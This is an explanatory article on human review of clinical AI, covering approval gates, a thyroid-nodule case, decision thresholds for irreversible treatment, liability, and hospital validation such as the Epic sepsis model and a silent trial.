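# Human Review of Clinical AI: Approval Gates, Irreversible Decisions and Liability

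## How an AI recommendation becomes a medical act

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that finds patterns in large datasets and applies them to diagnosing or treating patients. Most of it works as clinical decision support, which gives information or a recommendation about a particular patient to a clinician, who decides what to do. A radiologist may see an outline around a shadow on a scan, and an emergency nurse may see a number that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis. Neither output affects the patient until a licensed person acts on it. A sign-off is a clinician's recorded approval of an AI output, by which the clinician takes responsibility for it. An override is a decision to act against the recommendation. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) points out that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization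 all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them.

### The kinds of tool and their use

Clinicians encounter four main kinds of clinical AI. Risk scores use a patient's record to estimate a probability, such as the chance that someone in an emergency department will need intensive care. Image readers mark or classify findings on scans, slides and photographs. Generative assistants use large language models to write text such as visit notes, research summaries and replies to patients. Agents carry out steps in the hospital's computer systems, such as ordering a blood test or writing a prescription.

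Regulators treat these tools unevenly. Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe emergency risk scores as often locally developed and unregulated, radiology tools as regulated medical device software, and generative AI in primary care as often general-purpose and unregulated. American law has its own test for when decision support counts as a device. The tools also differ in what a reviewer can check. A radiologist who doubts an AI's reading of a scan can look at the same scan. A risk score is usually a number that nobody at the bedside can recompute. To check a generated note, the clinician must remember what the patient said. An agent's order may already be complete when the clinician sees it, and need only a click to approve.

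In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of US physicians surveyed named at least one use of AI in their practices, compared with 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The comparison is rough because the association changed the list of uses and the answer options between waves. The association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026) reports a rise from 38% in 2023 to 81% in 2026, but the 81% includes the 9% of respondents who were unsure which tools their practice offered. The 2026 survey collected self-reports from 1,692 physicians between 15 January and 2 February.

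Most of the reported use is paperwork and reading. 39% of respondents used AI to summarize medical research and standards of care, up from 13% in 2024, and 30% used it for discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes. Only 17% used it to assist with diagnosis, up from 12%, though that is where a recommendation can lead most directly to an injection or surgery.

### One nodule, from scan to surgery

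Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe a routine case of that sort. An endocrinologist, or hormone specialist, uses ultrasound to examine a patient's thyroid, a gland at the front of the neck, and finds a nodule. The endocrinologist judges it to be a benign cyst, a harmless sac of fluid, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer.

Before any test, the endocrinologist is more likely to be right. *Evaluation and Management of Thyroid Nodules*, a British consensus statement (Moorthy, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026), reports that thyroid nodules are detectable in up to 68% of people and that fewer than 10% are malignant. Most of the malignant ones are tiny, slow-growing cancers that rarely affect survival.

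**From image to score.** Koios DS, ultrasound software from the New York firm Koios Medical, is one example of how such a flag can arise. The FDA (2026) cleared version 3.8 for the US market on 2 July. The user marks the nodule on two views, one across it and one along its length, and the program sends the marked regions to a server. The software assesses only what somebody has selected, so a person can stop the chain at this first step. The server returns five descriptors: composition (solid or cystic), brightness, shape, margin, and any small bright spots. The software converts these into points on the American College of Radiology's TI-RADS scale, where more points mean more suspicion. An optional "AI Adapter", a separate estimate of cancer risk derived directly from the image, can then raise or lower the score.

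In this case nearly everything depends on composition. TI-RADS classifies a cystic or almost completely cystic nodule as benign, whatever its other features. In the company's tests, agreement between the software and physicians on composition was 0.52, where 1 is perfect. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in thyroid ultrasound*, also describe agreement between experienced radiologists on the key features of malignancy as only moderate to fair. *Agreement, Calibration, and Exploratory Performance of AI-Based Ultrasound in Thyroid Nodule Assessment* notes that even small differences in how a person and a program classify a feature can change the nodule's score, which guides the decision to biopsy.

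**From display to decision.** The result appears while the physician is reading the scan, and the software can export it into the patient's draft report. The physician can edit the descriptors and leave out the AI Adapter. This step is the main gate in the chain. A gate is a point where a decision waits until it meets a stated condition and a named person or body approves it.

In the company's tests on 650 nodules, the system recommended biopsy for 70.0% of the cancers and correctly spared 62.9% of the benign nodules. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 nodules were cancers, the top of the range that Moorthy and colleagues give, the system would recommend biopsy for 70 cancers and about 334 benign nodules. Roughly five in six of its biopsy recommendations would therefore be for benign nodules. This estimate is only a guide, because every nodule in the test set had already gone to biopsy or surgery,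 and such nodules are not a random sample of those seen in a clinic. It also doesn't show that the endocrinologist was right, since the average physician in the same tests raised significantly more false alarms than the system did, according to the company's summary, which the FDA published with its clearance.

If the endocrinologist accepts the flag, the nodule enters the record as suspicious. If not, Toro-Tobon and colleagues expect the endocrinologist to have to document the override, reassure the patient and justify forgoing biopsy. If the algorithm turns out to be right, the patient is diagnosed late and the clinician faces liability for the delay. In Koios DS, the correction may take one edit, changing the composition to cystic, but its effect depends on the version. In version 3.6, points from the other descriptors still counted after that change, so the score could remain suspicious.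 Version 3.8 sets those points to zero. As a middle course, the endocrinologist can repeat the scan later.

The usual next test is fine-needle aspiration, in which a clinician draws cells out of the nodule for a pathologist to examine. British practice grades nodules on ultrasound from U1 to U5. Under the guidelines that Moorthy and colleagues supplement, a benign nodule (U2) does not need aspiration unless something else is worrying, such as a paralysed vocal cord, while indeterminate, suspicious and malignant nodules (U3 to U5) do. Size also matters. A suspicious nodule over 1 cm should be considered for aspiration, but one between 5 and 10 mm may go to follow-up ultrasound instead. Aspiration would thus follow from the software's reading of the nodule as cancer but not from the endocrinologist's reading of it as a cyst. The clinician can decline to order the aspiration, the person performing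 it can object, and the patient can refuse. They may have little time to decide, because British specialist clinics aim to offer the scan and any aspiration at the first visit.

Aspiration does little physical harm. For a true cyst, the matter would probably end here, with fluid drawn off and a benign report. Results for other nodules are less clear. Moorthy and colleagues put the chance of cancer at 0% to 5% after a benign result, and at 25% and 31% for the two indeterminate categories. They also report that clinicians still disagree about what to do when a worrying ultrasound is followed by a benign biopsy. A flag that the endocrinologist accepted at the start can therefore still cause doubt after a reassuring biopsy.

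In Britain, a team that includes a surgeon, an endocrinologist, an oncologist and a pathologist discusses difficult cases. The team, the surgeon or the patient can halt the process before surgery. But the nodule is already labelled "suspicious" when they consider it, and they need a reason to remove that label.

Treatment of thyroid cancer usually begins with removal of one lobe or the whole gland, although doctors can defer surgery for some small cancers and monitor them by ultrasound, according to Clinical Thyroidology for the Public, the American Thyroid Association's series for patients. Either operation may be suitable for a cancer of 2 to 4 cm confined to one lobe. Doctors should tell patients who choose the smaller operation that there is a 20% risk of it becoming a total removal, according to the same series. The complications surgeons most want to avoid are damage to the nerve that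 moves the vocal cords and loss of parathyroid function, which disrupts the body's calcium levels (Medas, 2026). Some patients have surgery because their biopsy was indeterminate, and learn only afterwards that the nodule was benign. Removal is permanent, and a person without a thyroid takes replacement hormone for life.

### In the loop, on the loop, autonomous

The nodule's path is an example of a human in the loop, an arrangement in which no AI output takes effect until a person approves it. Koios DS falls into this category, and its stated limitations include a warning against basing a patient's management on its analysis alone. Engineers also use the phrase more loosely. *Advances in Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence for Healthcare* (2026) counts experts who label training data as humans in the loop, although they never see the patients the finished tool will assess.

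With a human on the loop, the AI acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. Automated insulin delivery works this way. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, a program adjusts the pump, and the wearer watches the readings and can suspend the dose. (Many of these programs are conventional control algorithms with no machine learning in them, but the arrangement is the same.)

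Autonomous clinical AI is a system whose output takes effect without a clinician approving the individual case. Since 2018 the FDA has allowed such software to screen people with diabetes for retinal damage. A staff member photographs the eye and the software returns a result. If the result is positive, the patient is referred to an eye specialist. Passing a case from the AI to a clinician in this way is called escalation. If the result is negative, the patient goes home without a doctor having looked at the photograph. An insulin pump also fits this definition, because no clinician approves each dose, but it differs from the retinal software in that somebody watches it while it runs.

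Changing the thyroid tool's arrangement would affect what happens when the endocrinologist does nothing. With an in-the-loop arrangement, an unanswered flag leads to no biopsy. With an on-the-loop arrangement, the software would order the biopsy, which would go ahead unless the endocrinologist cancelled it in time. An autonomous version would book it without the endocrinologist's input.

Oversight can also involve more than approving single cases. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as deliberate monitoring and intervention to reduce a system's risks. They distinguish between the radiologist who corrects one patient's report, the developer who watches for declining accuracy across many patients, and the compliance officer who can demand retraining. Each needs enough understanding to notice a problem and enough control to correct it.

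### What "copilot" promises, and who answers

Vendors and doctors often call in-the-loop AI a copilot. The term implies that the software only advises while the clinician decides, and that the clinician is therefore morally responsible for the decision. The American Medical Association endorses both claims. Its chief executive, John Whyte, said in the survey announcement that AI should "enhance—not replace—physicians". The association's publication *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) states that software may generate information and identify patterns, while physicians remain responsible for weighing risks and making decisions that suit the particular patient. The metaphor is loose, because an aircraft's copilot holds a licence, can land the plane and shares the blame for a crash. Software may be able to perform the task, but it holds no licence and does not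 share the blame.

If the decision about the nodule goes wrong, three parties may be responsible, and *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* gives the grounds for each. Clinicians may be held responsible because they make the final decision and are expected to verify the AI's output. The hospital may share liability if it deployed an unsafe or untested tool, trained its staff poorly or failed to organise oversight. The developer may be liable if the system is flawed.

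The developer, the hospital and the doctor each controlled something that the others did not. Koios Medical decided how its software would score a cystic nodule, and changed that scoring between versions. A hospital decides when to install the new version and how many scans to book into a morning. The endocrinologist examined the patient and handled the probe. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* argues that in endoscopy, where the same problem arises, it would be wrong to assign all responsibility to a doctor who cannot inspect the training data or modify an update. It says developers should answer for validation and documented limits, and hospitals for local testing, training and monitoring. Toro-Tobon and colleagues object that clinician review in practice shifts the burden towards doctors.

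The American Medical Association asked physicians to rank seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their willingness to adopt it. Clear liability frameworks had the best average rank, and 31% of respondents put them first.

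## Why medicine does not learn by trial and error on irreversible decisions

If the flag on the endocrinologist's screen was wrong and a surgeon has already removed the thyroid, the operation cannot be undone. Software companies are used to releasing a program, collecting complaints and sending out a corrected version. The usual objection to working this way in medicine combines two claims that are supported by different reasons.

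One claim is that a patient can have a first operation only once, which is mostly a fact about bodies. The other is that the maker of a tool may not release it with faults and fix them by trying it on patients. This is a moral rule about who bears the risks of learning, and it applies even where the bodily harm is slight. If retinal screening software misses early disease, the clinic can photograph the same eye next year, but that doesn't entitle the company to use the patient to find the fault.

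A decision is irreversible if, once a clinician has acted on it, nobody can undo its main effects on the patient without an unacceptable burden. Irreversibility is therefore a matter of degree. A wrong dose of a short-acting drug wears off by itself. Hormone tablets replace most of the function of a lost thyroid, but no tablet repairs a severed nerve to the vocal cords. Removing one lobe of the thyroid instead of the whole gland leaves open the choice about the other lobe.

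### Grounds for the two claims

The Belmont Report, a 1979 statement of research ethics by a US national commission, supports both claims. The Department of Health and Human Services reproduces it in full in *Read the Belmont Report*. The commission made the old maxim "do no harm" (non-maleficence) an obligation, alongside a second obligation to maximise benefits and minimise harms. For an individual patient, the maxim is strictest when nobody can repair the harm.

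Consent also has to come before the act, because a patient cannot refuse an operation that has already happened. The commission divided consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness, and held that the duty to check a person's understanding grows with the seriousness of the risk. It was writing about research subjects, but the same reasoning applies to a patient deciding about surgery.

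The rule for makers needs further justification, because a company could reply that its second version will help far more people than the first one hurt. The commission cited the physiologist Claude Bernard, who held that one should not injure one person whatever the benefit to others. It also had in mind the Tuskegee study, in which researchers withheld effective treatment from poor black men with syphilis to avoid interrupting their observations. The men harmed in that study were not the people who stood to benefit from it. Something similar is true, on a much smaller scale, of patients harmed by a faulty first version.

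The Belmont Report separates practice from research by purpose. Practice is intended solely to improve an individual patient's well-being and has a reasonable expectation of success, while research tests a hypothesis to produce knowledge that applies beyond that patient. The report says that an activity with any element of research should undergo review. Trying something new does not by itself count as research, but the report calls for formal research on radically new procedures at an early stage. The report doesn't discuss software, but a company that puts a tool into clinics to find out where it fails is testing a hypothesis on the people there. By the report's standard, a committee should have reviewed the test, and those people should have had a chance to decline.

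The rule still allows learning from patients. The commission conceded that avoiding harm requires learning what is harmful, and that people may be exposed to risk in the process. The rule also allows repairs, such as Koios Medical's change to the scoring of cysts. It does not allow exposing patients to faults that the maker could have found some other way, for example in a silent trial, where the AI runs on live patients' data but its outputs are hidden from the clinicians treating them.

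### How sure a doctor has to be

A surgeon who accepts all this still has to operate on some people without being certain that they are ill. In 1975 Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, two American physicians, published a method for working out how probable a disease must be before treatment is the better bet. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate it with exact definitions. Let B be the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, compared with leaving that patient untreated. Let H be the net harm of treating a patient who doesn't have it, and p the probability of disease. Treatment is then worth

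pB − (1 − p)H

compared with doing nothing. Setting this to zero gives the threshold:

p* = H / (H + B)

The doctor should treat only if the probability of disease is above p*. If the treatment's harm and benefit are equal, this threshold is 50%. A safe, effective drug has a low threshold, so doctors may reasonably prescribe one on a suspicion too weak to justify surgery.

Suppose an operation brings 10 units of health benefit to a patient who has the disease and does 8 units of harm to a patient who doesn't. Operating is worthwhile when the chance of disease is above 8/18, or about 44%. For a patient whose chance is 0.5, the expected gain from operating is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1 unit.

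Both quantities depend on the patient. A professional singer might dread damage to the vocal cords twice as much as other people do. If that doubles H to 16, the threshold rises to about 62%, and the same operation at the same probability of disease becomes a mistake. Djulbegovic and colleagues include such a weight in their version of the model for this reason. A clinical AI tool that outputs a risk score supplies only p. Two patients with identical scans and scores can rightly make opposite choices, so somebody has to find out how each patient weighs the harm and benefit before the operation.

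Doctors have not used the model widely, partly because its thresholds often look implausibly different from the ones they act on. Djulbegovic and colleagues suggest that people don't reason by expected value and are influenced partly by regret. They also find that doctors have misapplied the formula, which works only if the probability of disease and the value of the outcomes are independent. They are not independent when the "disease" is the event that treatment should prevent, such as a second blood clot. In that case, the doctor should take the underlying condition as certain and compare the risk of the event with a different threshold, the harm of treatment divided by the share of events that treatment prevents. If a blood thinner seriously harmed 3% of patients and prevented three quarters of clots, the threshold would be 4%.

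### The value of waiting

The 1975 formula applies when a doctor has already done every appropriate test. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) deals with the more common situation, in which one more test is available. It replaces the single threshold with two. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without further testing above the upper one, and test and act on the result between them.

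Economists had meanwhile reached a related result in studying land use. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the French economist Claude Henry in the same year, asked when a society should build on wild land if it can't get the wilderness back. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, presents the argument using two periods. Building in the first period also commits the land for the second, while leaving it alone lets the owner choose in the second period, knowing what each option is worth.

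An owner who ignores the chance to learn picks the choice with the higher average value. An owner who waits learns the true values before choosing and does at least as well on average, because the average of the best values is never lower than the best of the average values. The difference between these two averages is the quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

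The owner's choice can also be applied to the patient with the 0.5 chance of disease. Suppose that a perfect test will be ready soon, and that waiting for it causes a loss of 1 through worry, repeat visits and progress of the disease. The table also includes a treatment that the doctor could stop, with a loss of 1, after learning that the patient is healthy.

| Choice | If the patient is ill | If the patient is healthy | Average |
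|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Operate now | 10 | −8 | 1 |
| Wait for the test, then operate only if ill | 9 | −1 | 4 |
| Start the stoppable treatment now | 10 | −1 | 4.5 |

The 1975 formula correctly favours operating over doing nothing, but waiting for the test is better than either. Knowing the diagnosis before choosing raises the average from 1 to 5, a gain of 4, and the patient loses only 1 to get it. With these numbers, the two thresholds in the 1980 paper are 10% and 87.5%. A surgeon should leave the patient alone below 10%, operate at once above 87.5%, and wait for the test in between.

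In the last row, the doctor can stop the treatment, so the harm to a healthy patient falls from 8 to 1. Treating now is then better than waiting, and the threshold for treating rather than doing nothing drops from 44% to 9%. This holds only if the doctor learns in time whether the patient is healthy. If nobody ever reviews a drug that a patient could safely stop, it is in effect as harmful as an irreversible one.

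Real tests are imperfect. If the patient waited for a test only as accurate as Koios DS was in its maker's tests, and had the operation only after a positive result, waiting would be worth about 2 before subtracting the loss from delay and about 1 after, practically the same as operating at once. Fisher points out more generally that the option to postpone has value only because the decision maker learns by waiting.

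That condition matters for human review of AI because a sign-off is a pause before an act. An endocrinologist who uses the pause to compare an old scan, feel the neck or ask what the patient fears most gains information, which is worth more when the next step is harder to reverse. One who signs without looking delays the step and learns nothing. Irreversibility is therefore a good reason for an approval gate where the reviewer gathers information, but a much weaker reason for an approval gate in itself.

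*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the prospect of learning justifies holding back from irreversible steps more widely than economists had recognised, but that the effect fails when people are very unwilling to trade well-being in one period for well-being in another. A patient in severe pain may be in that position, because better information next month is worth little to someone who can't bear to wait for it.

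### When delay is the irreversible act

If the harm from delay in the example is greater than 4, operating now is the better choice, even though the operation is still irreversible and the test is still perfect. Such cases are common in emergency medicine. In a stroke caused by a blocked artery, brain tissue dies while the doctors deliberate. In sepsis, the body's runaway response to infection, a patient can go from fever to organ failure in hours. If software flags a probable stroke and the flag sits in a queue until a radiologist is free, the wait amounts to an irreversible decision to delay treatment that no clinician signed off on.

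Deciding when to put a patient on the waiting list for a new heart is a slower process, but it carries both risks. *A Decision Rule for Determining the Optimal Transplant Listing Window* (Delaney, 2021) models this decision for patients who were born with a single working ventricle and had the Fontan, a childhood operation that reroutes the circulation but eventually fails. A transplant is irreversible, its outcome is uncertain, and the cardiologist can list the patient later, so waiting has value. But if the patient declines quickly, the cardiologist can miss the period in which a transplant would have worked.

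Delaney's rule therefore sets two boundaries on the cardiologist's belief that a transplant would succeed. That belief starts at 50% and changes as signs accumulate, such as the state of the liver or the number of earlier operations. The patient is too well to list if the belief is above the upper boundary and too sick if it is below the lower one. The cardiologist should list the patient earlier, while they are still reasonably well, if the expected wait for an organ is long, if life expectancy without a transplant is short, or if decline is fast. But listing too early can shorten a patient's life. Someone who has a year to live without a transplant, waits eight months for a heart and dies in surgery loses four months. Delaney applied the rule only to hypothetical patients, and some of its inputs would have to be estimated from past records before any clinic could use it.

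Treatment can also keep options open. *Cost-effectiveness, pharmaceutical pricing and the value flower* discusses the idea that prolonging a patient's life gives them a chance to benefit from medical advances that don't yet exist. If two treatments have the same expected gain in quality-adjusted life years, a patient might therefore prefer the one that prolongs life more.

### How much trial and error medicine already does

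Doctors regularly try treatments to find out whether they work, so the claim that medicine does not learn by trial and error holds only for irreversible decisions. In dose titration, for example, an endocrinologist treating a patient whose thyroid has been removed guesses the right dose of replacement hormone, tests the patient's blood some weeks later and adjusts the dose. In a trial of therapy, a doctor who suspects asthma may prescribe an inhaler and treat the response as evidence about the diagnosis.

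Watchful waiting is the most common way to iterate without treating. *Too much medicine* describes it as letting time pass before an intervention, with the patient involved, and cites the US National Cancer Institute's definition of it as close observation with no treatment unless symptoms appear or change. Doctors use it when a condition progresses slowly or when the risks of treatment exceed the likely benefit. Both can be true of small thyroid cancers.

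*The effect of watchful waiting compared to immediate test ordering instructions* reports a randomised trial among general practitioners whose patients had unexplained complaints. Watchful waiting was feasible and did not lead to delayed testing within the first six weeks. The trialists added that doctors should also weigh what immediate tests would have detected, and that it remained unclear whether practitioners would wait outside a study.

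The second, *Quantifying patient preferences for symptomatic breast clinic referral*, is a decision analysis of women with breast symptoms. As the threshold model predicts, waiting was an acceptable alternative to immediate referral while cancer was improbable, and referral became the better strategy once cancer was two and a half times more likely than the analysis assumed for watchful waiting. The women's preferences also mattered, and the study recommends a randomised trial before anyone relies on the result.

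When doctors use trial and error in ordinary care, the patient who bears the error also gets the correction. A patient whose first dose was too high gets a lower second dose. The patient has usually agreed to this, knows that the doctor is adjusting the treatment along the way, and can report a problem soon after it occurs. When a company patches a diagnostic program, a patient who got a wrong result from the old version may not benefit from the patch. So although trial and error is common in ordinary care, this does little to weaken the rule against using patients to find and fix a tool's faults.

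Doctors also try to take smaller, safer steps before an irreversible one, such as a needle aspiration before thyroid surgery. An AI recommendation should prompt the next small, reversible step rather than let someone skip it.

### The case that the line itself does harm

The distinction between practice and research has serious critics, including some who helped to create it. In *The historical foundations of the research-practice distinction in bioethics*, Beauchamp and Saghai (2012) call the Belmont version a "segregation model" because it keeps the two conceptually apart. The following year, Nancy Kass, Ruth Faden and colleagues proposed abandoning the distinction. According to the Hastings Center's announcement of their two articles, *Experts Propose Overhaul of Ethics Oversight of Research* (2013), one of them was the main architect of the framework they wanted to replace.

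Their alternative is the learning health system, in which hospitals collect evidence from every patient during ordinary care and use it to improve that care. *Ethical oversight in quality improvement and quality improvement research* summarises the main moral claim behind the proposal, that it is unethical to leave information from the point of care unused. On this view, the line between research and practice protects the wrong people. A hospital may need an ethics committee's approval to study whether computer reminders reduce prescribing errors, although the study adds almost no risk, while a surgeon may need no one's approval to adopt an unproven operation as "practice".

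For example, about 40,000 American women with breast cancer received high-dose chemotherapy followed by a bone marrow transplant on weak evidence, while only about 1,000 joined the clinical trial. The trial found no advantage over standard treatment and a good deal of serious harm. Tens of thousands of women had therefore undergone an irreversible treatment without anyone using their outcomes to learn whether it worked. In *Fit for Purpose*, Morain, Kass and Faden (2025) argue that the vast majority of clinical decisions still lack high-quality evidence.

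A hospital that uses an AI thyroid tool has its patients' scans, the tool's flags and the eventual biopsy results. Linking these records to find out where the tool goes wrong may count as research and require review, while switching the tool on may not. If so, the rules make it easier for the hospital to use the tool without studying its errors.

Selby and Krumholz (2013), who criticize the proposal in *Ethical Oversight*, find the goal of learning from each patient attractive but warn that integrating research with care is not easy. Bioethics Today's *Rethinking the Belmont Report* raises a sharper worry about later plans to redraw the boundary between research and care. If the definition of research shrinks, some activities will no longer have to meet its ethical standards, and the danger is greatest when the physician, the institution or the sponsor has a personal stake in success. A company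 that sells a diagnostic tool has such a stake in what the hospital learns about the tool.

The objection seems right about studies that compare accepted treatments or add a safeguard to usual care, because no participant gets worse care than patients already get. It is much less persuasive about an untested tool, which may well be worse than usual care. The learning health system's own principles also do not allow a company to release a tool first and fix it later. *Accommodating quality and service improvement research within existing ethical principles* lists the seven obligations in Faden's framework, which include giving each patient optimal clinical care and not imposing non-clinical risks. Knowingly leaving patients with a faulty tool would immediately breach the obligation of optimal care. The framework adds a duty that applies after release, so a hospital that uses the tool and never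 checks the outcomes is also doing wrong.

The chemotherapy case is strong evidence that practice without research can kill people, but it doesn't measure how many people lighter review would save. Several recent proposals would keep review but adjust how strict it is. Fernandez Lynch and Kramer (2025), in *Facilitating Efficient and Ethical Trials*, want oversight and consent requirements to match the risk and burden that a study adds. Morain and colleagues would have reviewers consider whether the patient has an available and meaningful decision to make. That question suits AI studies well, because patients can hardly choose which version of a program reads their scan but can choose whether to have surgery based on the result.

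### Reserving decisions for people

Some writers would keep certain kinds of clinical decisions under human authority, regardless of what the AI has shown it can do. *An Expanded Framework for Governing Autonomous Clinical Systems* calls these "ethical redlines".

The argument begins with how doctors earn trust. A medical student with perfect scores on every licensing exam still may not practise alone, because the profession also requires years of supervised work in which the student makes decisions and bears the consequences. High benchmark scores show only competence. Patients also rely on licensing boards, malpractice courts and peer review, all of which need an identifiable person to hold accountable. In some kinds of care, such as palliative medicine, the relationship with someone who shares responsibility is part of the treatment. On this view, performing like a physician does not qualify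 an AI system for deployment unless it can also be held accountable like one.

The case for requiring human review has to rest on the claim that a person should answer for the act, because neither irreversibility nor the patient's values require a human reviewer. Irreversibility is a reason to gather more information before acting, whether it comes from a person or a program. If a program were reliably better than the surgeon at telling cancer from a cyst, the permanence of surgery would be a reason to rely on the program. Patients could in principle state their values to a machine, much as Djulbegovic and colleagues enter them in an equation.

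That claim is reasonable, but it supports only part of the proposal. A hospital or manufacturer can also be made to pay for harm and can lose its permission to operate, and regulators already let some devices act without a clinician on roughly that basis. The case for involving a person is stronger when the decision depends on what a patient's life is worth to that patient, as in withdrawing treatment from someone who is dying. A more accurate prediction doesn't settle that question, and families may reasonably want to argue it with someone who can be moved by what they say.

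The case for requiring human approval of irreversible decisions "regardless of capability" is weakest in emergencies. The rule would apply even overnight in a hospital with no stroke specialist on duty, and the delay in finding one would harm the patient.

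## What a tool must pass before it touches care

A hospital that doesn't want to discover a tool's faults on its patients usually puts the tool through a series of gates between proposal and routine use. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* sets out a typical sequence: development, tests on data from other places and later dates, a silent trial, a small live study, a randomised trial, and surveillance after release. The hospital also needs a point of entry before this sequence and a way to withdraw the tool afterwards.

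These gates are often the only ones a tool must pass. I. Glenn Cohen, who directs Harvard Law School's centre for health law, says in the Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* that federal regulators never review the vast majority of medical AI.

### Registration and risk

Duke Health, a health system in North Carolina, has published much of its review process, called Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) Oversight. According to Duke AI Health's *New Requirements For Algorithms that Involve Patient Care at Duke*, staff must register every electronic algorithm that may affect patient care. The rule covers formulas that clinicians wrote by consensus as well as machine learning, so a team can't avoid review by arguing that its tool isn't AI. A committee co-chaired by a data scientist and a physician who runs clinical information systems decides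 what happens next, with help from three specialised subcommittees. The committee was overseeing 52 algorithms when its members described the process in print, according to Duke AI Health's *Duke Authors Introduce Framework for Clinical Algorithm Oversight*.

The committee has to know what a tool is for before it can decide how hard to test it. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* lists what such a committee should approve before deployment, including the intended use, the eligible patients, the prohibited uses, the data the tool depends on and a named clinical owner. Risk depends on the use as much as on the software. A sepsis score needs less proof when it puts a patient on a watch list than when it prompts a nurse to start treatment. A proposal should go no further if nobody can say what decision the tool will change, or if no clinical service will own it.

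### Local validation, and a model that went without it

Analysts next run the tool on the hospital's own patient records and compare its output with what happened to those patients. The committee judges whether the tool separates sick patients from healthy ones well enough, and with few enough false alarms, to be worth testing further. Many hospitals skipped this gate with the Epic Sepsis Model.

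More than half of US hospitals use Epic Systems' records software. Epic released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model calculates a sepsis risk score for each patient every 15 minutes. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of it on 38,455 hospital stays, including 2,552 in which the patient had sepsis. Their main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

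At the alert threshold tested, the model caught 33% of the patients with sepsis and missed the other 1,709, but it still raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to evaluate eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. If they had re-examined patients at every alert, looking for sepsis that would begin within four hours, they would have needed 109 evaluations per case, Healthcare Innovation reported. The alerts also added little to what doctors already knew. The model flagged only 183 septic patients whose doctors had not given them antibiotics in time.

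Epic's figures were higher mainly because of how the company had defined sepsis. It identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Antibiotics were also among the model's inputs, so its correct predictions could include sepsis that a doctor was already treating. The Michigan team discarded scores that came after a clinician had acted.

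Epic replied that the team had set a low threshold, which would produce more false alarms. It also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that associated the model with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. Epic's point about the threshold is correct but a weak defense, because the model already missed two thirds of the cases and would have missed more at a higher threshold. The AUROC also does not depend on the threshold. Other changes in sepsis care could also explain the Prisma result. The Michigan test needed only the model's scores and patient records, and a hospital can collect both before any alert reaches a nurse.

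Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different kind of algorithm, and each hospital can tune it to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems that had all tuned it this way. It outperformed the first version at every site and every threshold, but its results varied a good deal. The table shows its performance when each site sets the threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

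| Health system | AUROC | Threshold score | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Alerts per case found within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 21 |

With Emory's threshold, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of Michigan's sepsis cases. About the same share of flagged patients at Michigan had sepsis as in 2021, though the new version caught nearly twice the share of cases. This comparison is rough because the two studies defined sepsis differently. The model also gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, and 30% of Michigan's septic patients became septic in that gap.

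A committee should also check whether a vendor calculated its accuracy figure per hospital stay or per score. In another test of the second version, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the AUROC was 0.86 when each hospital stay was counted once but 0.62 when each score was counted separately. Staff respond to individual alerts, and about 24 were false for every true one.

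### Running the tool unseen

Live data can differ from stored data in unexpected ways. A silent trial reveals such differences without risk to patients, because the clinicians treating them can't see the tool's output. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage, would need surgery. The team hoped to spare the other infants invasive tests that involve catheters and radioactive tracers.

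The model had an AUROC of 0.90 on a held-out part of its original data. From August to December 2020, a separate research team ran it on new patients' scans while clinicians treated those patients as usual. The AUROC fell to 0.50, no better than guessing. The model classified all 523 kidney observations as obstructed, including the 387 that were not.

The new patients were younger, and more of their obstructed kidneys were on the right side. Adding age and side to the model raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main fault was the image format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUROC to 0.85. The team then retrained the model on both sets of data and ran a second silent trial with 202 patients. In that trial, the AUROC was 0.91, and the model caught 97% of the obstructed kidneys and correctly cleared 54% of the others. If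 the hospital had skipped the first silent trial, clinicians would have seen a warning on every scan.

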